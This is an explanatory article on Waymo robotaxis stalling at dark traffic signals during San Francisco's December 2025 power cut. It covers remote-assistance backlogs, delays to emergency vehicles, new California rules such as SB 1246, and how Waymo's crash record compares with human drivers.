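When a driverless car can't safely continue its trip, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach. That may be a parking space, the side of the road or the lane it is already in. "Risk" here mainly means the risk of a crash, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can block a fire engine even if it is unlikely to hit anyone.

Many stops are temporary. If the software is unsure about a junction, the car can wait and send a question to a remote worker, a process Waymo calls remote assistance. The worker might confirm that it is safe to go, and the car then drives on by itself. Because these workers mainly give guidance, they can't always clear a stuck car out of the way. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told a city hearing that firefighters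 can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that they sometimes have to move a car themselves because the remote worker can't.

Remote assistance is a form of deferral. If a remote worker wrongly tells a car to proceed and it crashes, the crash still counts against the driverless service, so the published crash rate includes crashes caused by either the car's or the worker's mistakes. The rate does not measure how long cars wait for an answer.

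### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply.

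The first signals failed around noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending well above the normal number of requests. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a public statement from the days after the power cut, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the later filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Someone had to fetch the car after the others, of which there were at most 64.

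Several accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED gave a similar figure, but there were only 829 cars in the area. The average was nearly two stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Waymo has not published how many different cars stalled.

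The 1,593 stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, since each took two minutes or more. The count includes cars stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, so some of that time had nothing to do with uncertainty. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, about 23% of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a long wait, so the true share must be lower. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a remote worker's confirmation, so the figure doesn't measure how well the software handled dark signals without help.

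### Why the requests piled up

Suppose 20 remote workers each need one minute to answer a request. At 18 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25 a minute, an increase of less than 40%, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will block the road for five minutes before a worker gets to it.

Cars usually request remote help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at once. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, although according to SFCTA the company declined to give its staffing ratio at the hearing.

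Philip Koopman, who also criticised Tesla's crash statistics, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that reading. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

Chow's rule for deciding when a system should abstain assigns the same penalty to every refusal. With driverless taxis, each extra stop does more harm than the last because it lengthens the queue for remote workers and adds to the traffic jam. A level of caution that suits one car at a dark junction can therefore be far too high for hundreds of cars at once.

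The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the number of requests, not lost connections. In an earthquake, though, the cars might be unable to reach the remote workers, in which case hiring more workers would not help.

### Who was delayed

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency on behalf of its emergency services too, describes three cases from fire department records:

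- At 2:20 pm, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

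Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. 911 calls that day were about 40% above average, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven recorded incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

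The city found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came in between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended service. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately while its cars are still on the road.

These numbers are probably too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. But SFMTA concedes that the stalled cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which would have caused jams anyway.

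In June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers had made five calls to the Waymo hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, describes how a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED.

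On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds before deploying their cars. A firefighters' union leader said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

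### Fewer stops and the opposite mistake

After the power cut, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information about why the signals are dark and send fewer requests. The company told the March hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a way to decide which problems to handle first.

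With fewer requests, the software crosses some junctions where it would previously have waited for a person to check. This amounts to lowering the threshold for acting, so errors may become more common. Waymo says the cars will cross such junctions "more decisively". Judging whether they will also cross them as safely would require crash figures for dark junctions before and after the change, and Waymo has published none.

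California's latest action against Waymo concerns cars that kept going when they should not have. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November 2026 and barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo then paused its freeway service everywhere. Nothing links these incidents to the changes made after the power cut, but they show why a company should not be judged only by how rarely its cars stop.

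### New rules on stopped cars

Until recently, companies had few duties to people obstructed by their stopped cars. Conklin (2026), writing for an association of Californian cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, notes that the law did not require a company to send anyone to the scene. A 2024 law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also lets police cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations and includes rules for keeping the cars out of emergency areas, as Asperin (2026) explains in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*.

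A further law, SB 1246, goes much further on stopped cars and remote workers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies must:

- let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely
- send a local technician when officials ask for one
- tell cities and counties when an outage affects their cars
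- track response times and report them to the state every quarter
- use remote drivers who are in the United States and have a US licence

A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. In the San Francisco case, 27 minutes after their first call, staff were still asking when Waymo's team would arrive, so even that delay might not have led to this fine. The fine could also depend on whether the 30 minutes begin when a dispatcher calls or when someone at the company answers.

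An early draft of the bill would have required one remote worker for every three cars and a technician within ten minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often the cars need help, and mentioned requests per hour, trip or mile as a measure of performance. This is a good objection, because a fleet that rarely needs help can manage with few workers on most days. But an average over ordinary days would not have predicted the queue in December, so a regulator would also need the number of requests in the busiest hour.

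### What the crash record shows

Waymo's safety page compares its driverless cars with human drivers over about 271 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The page gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the crash counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
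|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 78 | about 435 | 82% |

The first reduction is very large, but it is based on only about three serious crashes, so its 95% interval is roughly 85% to 99% even if the human figure is exactly right.

The human benchmark has to reflect where the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs. If they drive 30% of their miles in the centre, their average is 1.9. Taxis that drive 80% of their miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 3.4. If a taxi fleet with 1.9 crashes per million miles were compared with the city average, it would look no safer than human drivers, although it has 44% fewer crashes than they would have on the same mix of roads. The choice of roads made cars with Tesla's system look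 safer than they were, but it can make taxis look less safe than they are.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers the first 220 million miles, says the benchmark drivers were in the same areas over the same period. Quartz (2026) described them as travelling "identical routes", a stronger claim than Waymo makes. Matching by area may not remove every difference in weather, time of day or type of trip.

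In a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) broke the results down by type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the study as using 11 crash types and finding the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reductions as 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists and motorcyclists. The advantage may be smaller for minor crashes. In an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, crashes with any reported injury were 80% less frequent, but police-reported crashes only 55%.

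Insurance claims offer a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The greater age of the average car, a serious problem for Tesla's comparison, therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

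Waymo's record also avoids the problem of crashes just after a handover, because no human driver takes over the difficult parts of a trip. The company can still choose where and when to offer rides. When it suspended service during the power cut, its cars stopped adding miles in difficult conditions, while the human benchmark would normally include people who kept driving. One evening hardly changes a record of 271 million miles, but regular suspensions in bad weather could change it noticeably.

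### Harms that a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate does include some of the harm from stopping. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and another driver hits it from behind, the crash counts against Waymo even if the other driver was at fault. But if two other cars collide while trying to get around a stopped taxi, the taxi may not appear in the crash report. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late adds nothing to the crash rate, whatever happened to the patient. Nor do the dispatcher's 53 minutes on the phone, a blocked bus or a passenger stranded in a stopped car. (Waymo tells stranded passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but they may get out if they choose.)

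The case for letting cars stop when unsure is strong. At a dark junction, a wrong decision to go could kill someone, while waiting a few seconds does almost no harm. Waymo's low crash rate also benefits people who never chose to use the service, such as pedestrians. To cancel out that benefit, stopped cars would have to have caused around 55 deaths or serious injuries over the 271 million miles. The published incidents include far fewer, though nobody systematically records what happens to patients whose care is delayed by stopped cars.

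The case against relying on this record is that it comes almost entirely from ordinary days. A city needs to know what would happen if several thousand cars stopped during an earthquake, with fires burning and people trying to leave, and even a very low crash rate can't show that. San Francisco makes this argument in its filing, saying that preparing for larger fleets and emergencies matters more than settling exactly who caused which delay in December. It seems reasonable to accept that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers in normal traffic and still require the company to show that it can clear them from the streets in an emergency.

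Waymo saves money if it employs fewer remote workers and technicians, but when there are too few, firefighters, bus passengers and patients lose time. Unless the company pays for these delays, it has too little reason to prevent them. City officials told the March hearing that moving disabled cars was not their job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this.

### The figures that would settle the balance

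| Figure needed | What is public |
|---|---|
| Requests for help per mile or trip | Nothing, even for the day of the power cut |
| Stops of two minutes or more per mile | 1,593 stops for one day in one area, without the miles driven there |
| Minutes that stopped cars blocked a lane | Nothing from Waymo, which declined to say at the hearing |
| Time taken to answer first responders | San Francisco's records of 31 calls on one day |
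| Emergency vehicles delayed, and by how long | Individual cases in city records and the news |
| Crashes by severity | Regularly updated totals for about 271 million miles |

Some of the missing figures already exist. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* made companies report "stoppage events", stops of at least two minutes where the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its quarterly data on these stops as confidential, though it published the December total as an exception. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help. That argument supports publishing the number with an explanation, but it hardly justifies withholding how long each car stood in the road.

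San Francisco has been asking for this information for years. In City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), officials complained that Cruise, a rival service that has since closed, did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. City records showed that stops lasted from minutes to hours. SB 1246 will require companies to report their response times to the state from July 2028, but San Francisco will benefit fully only if it can see the reports.
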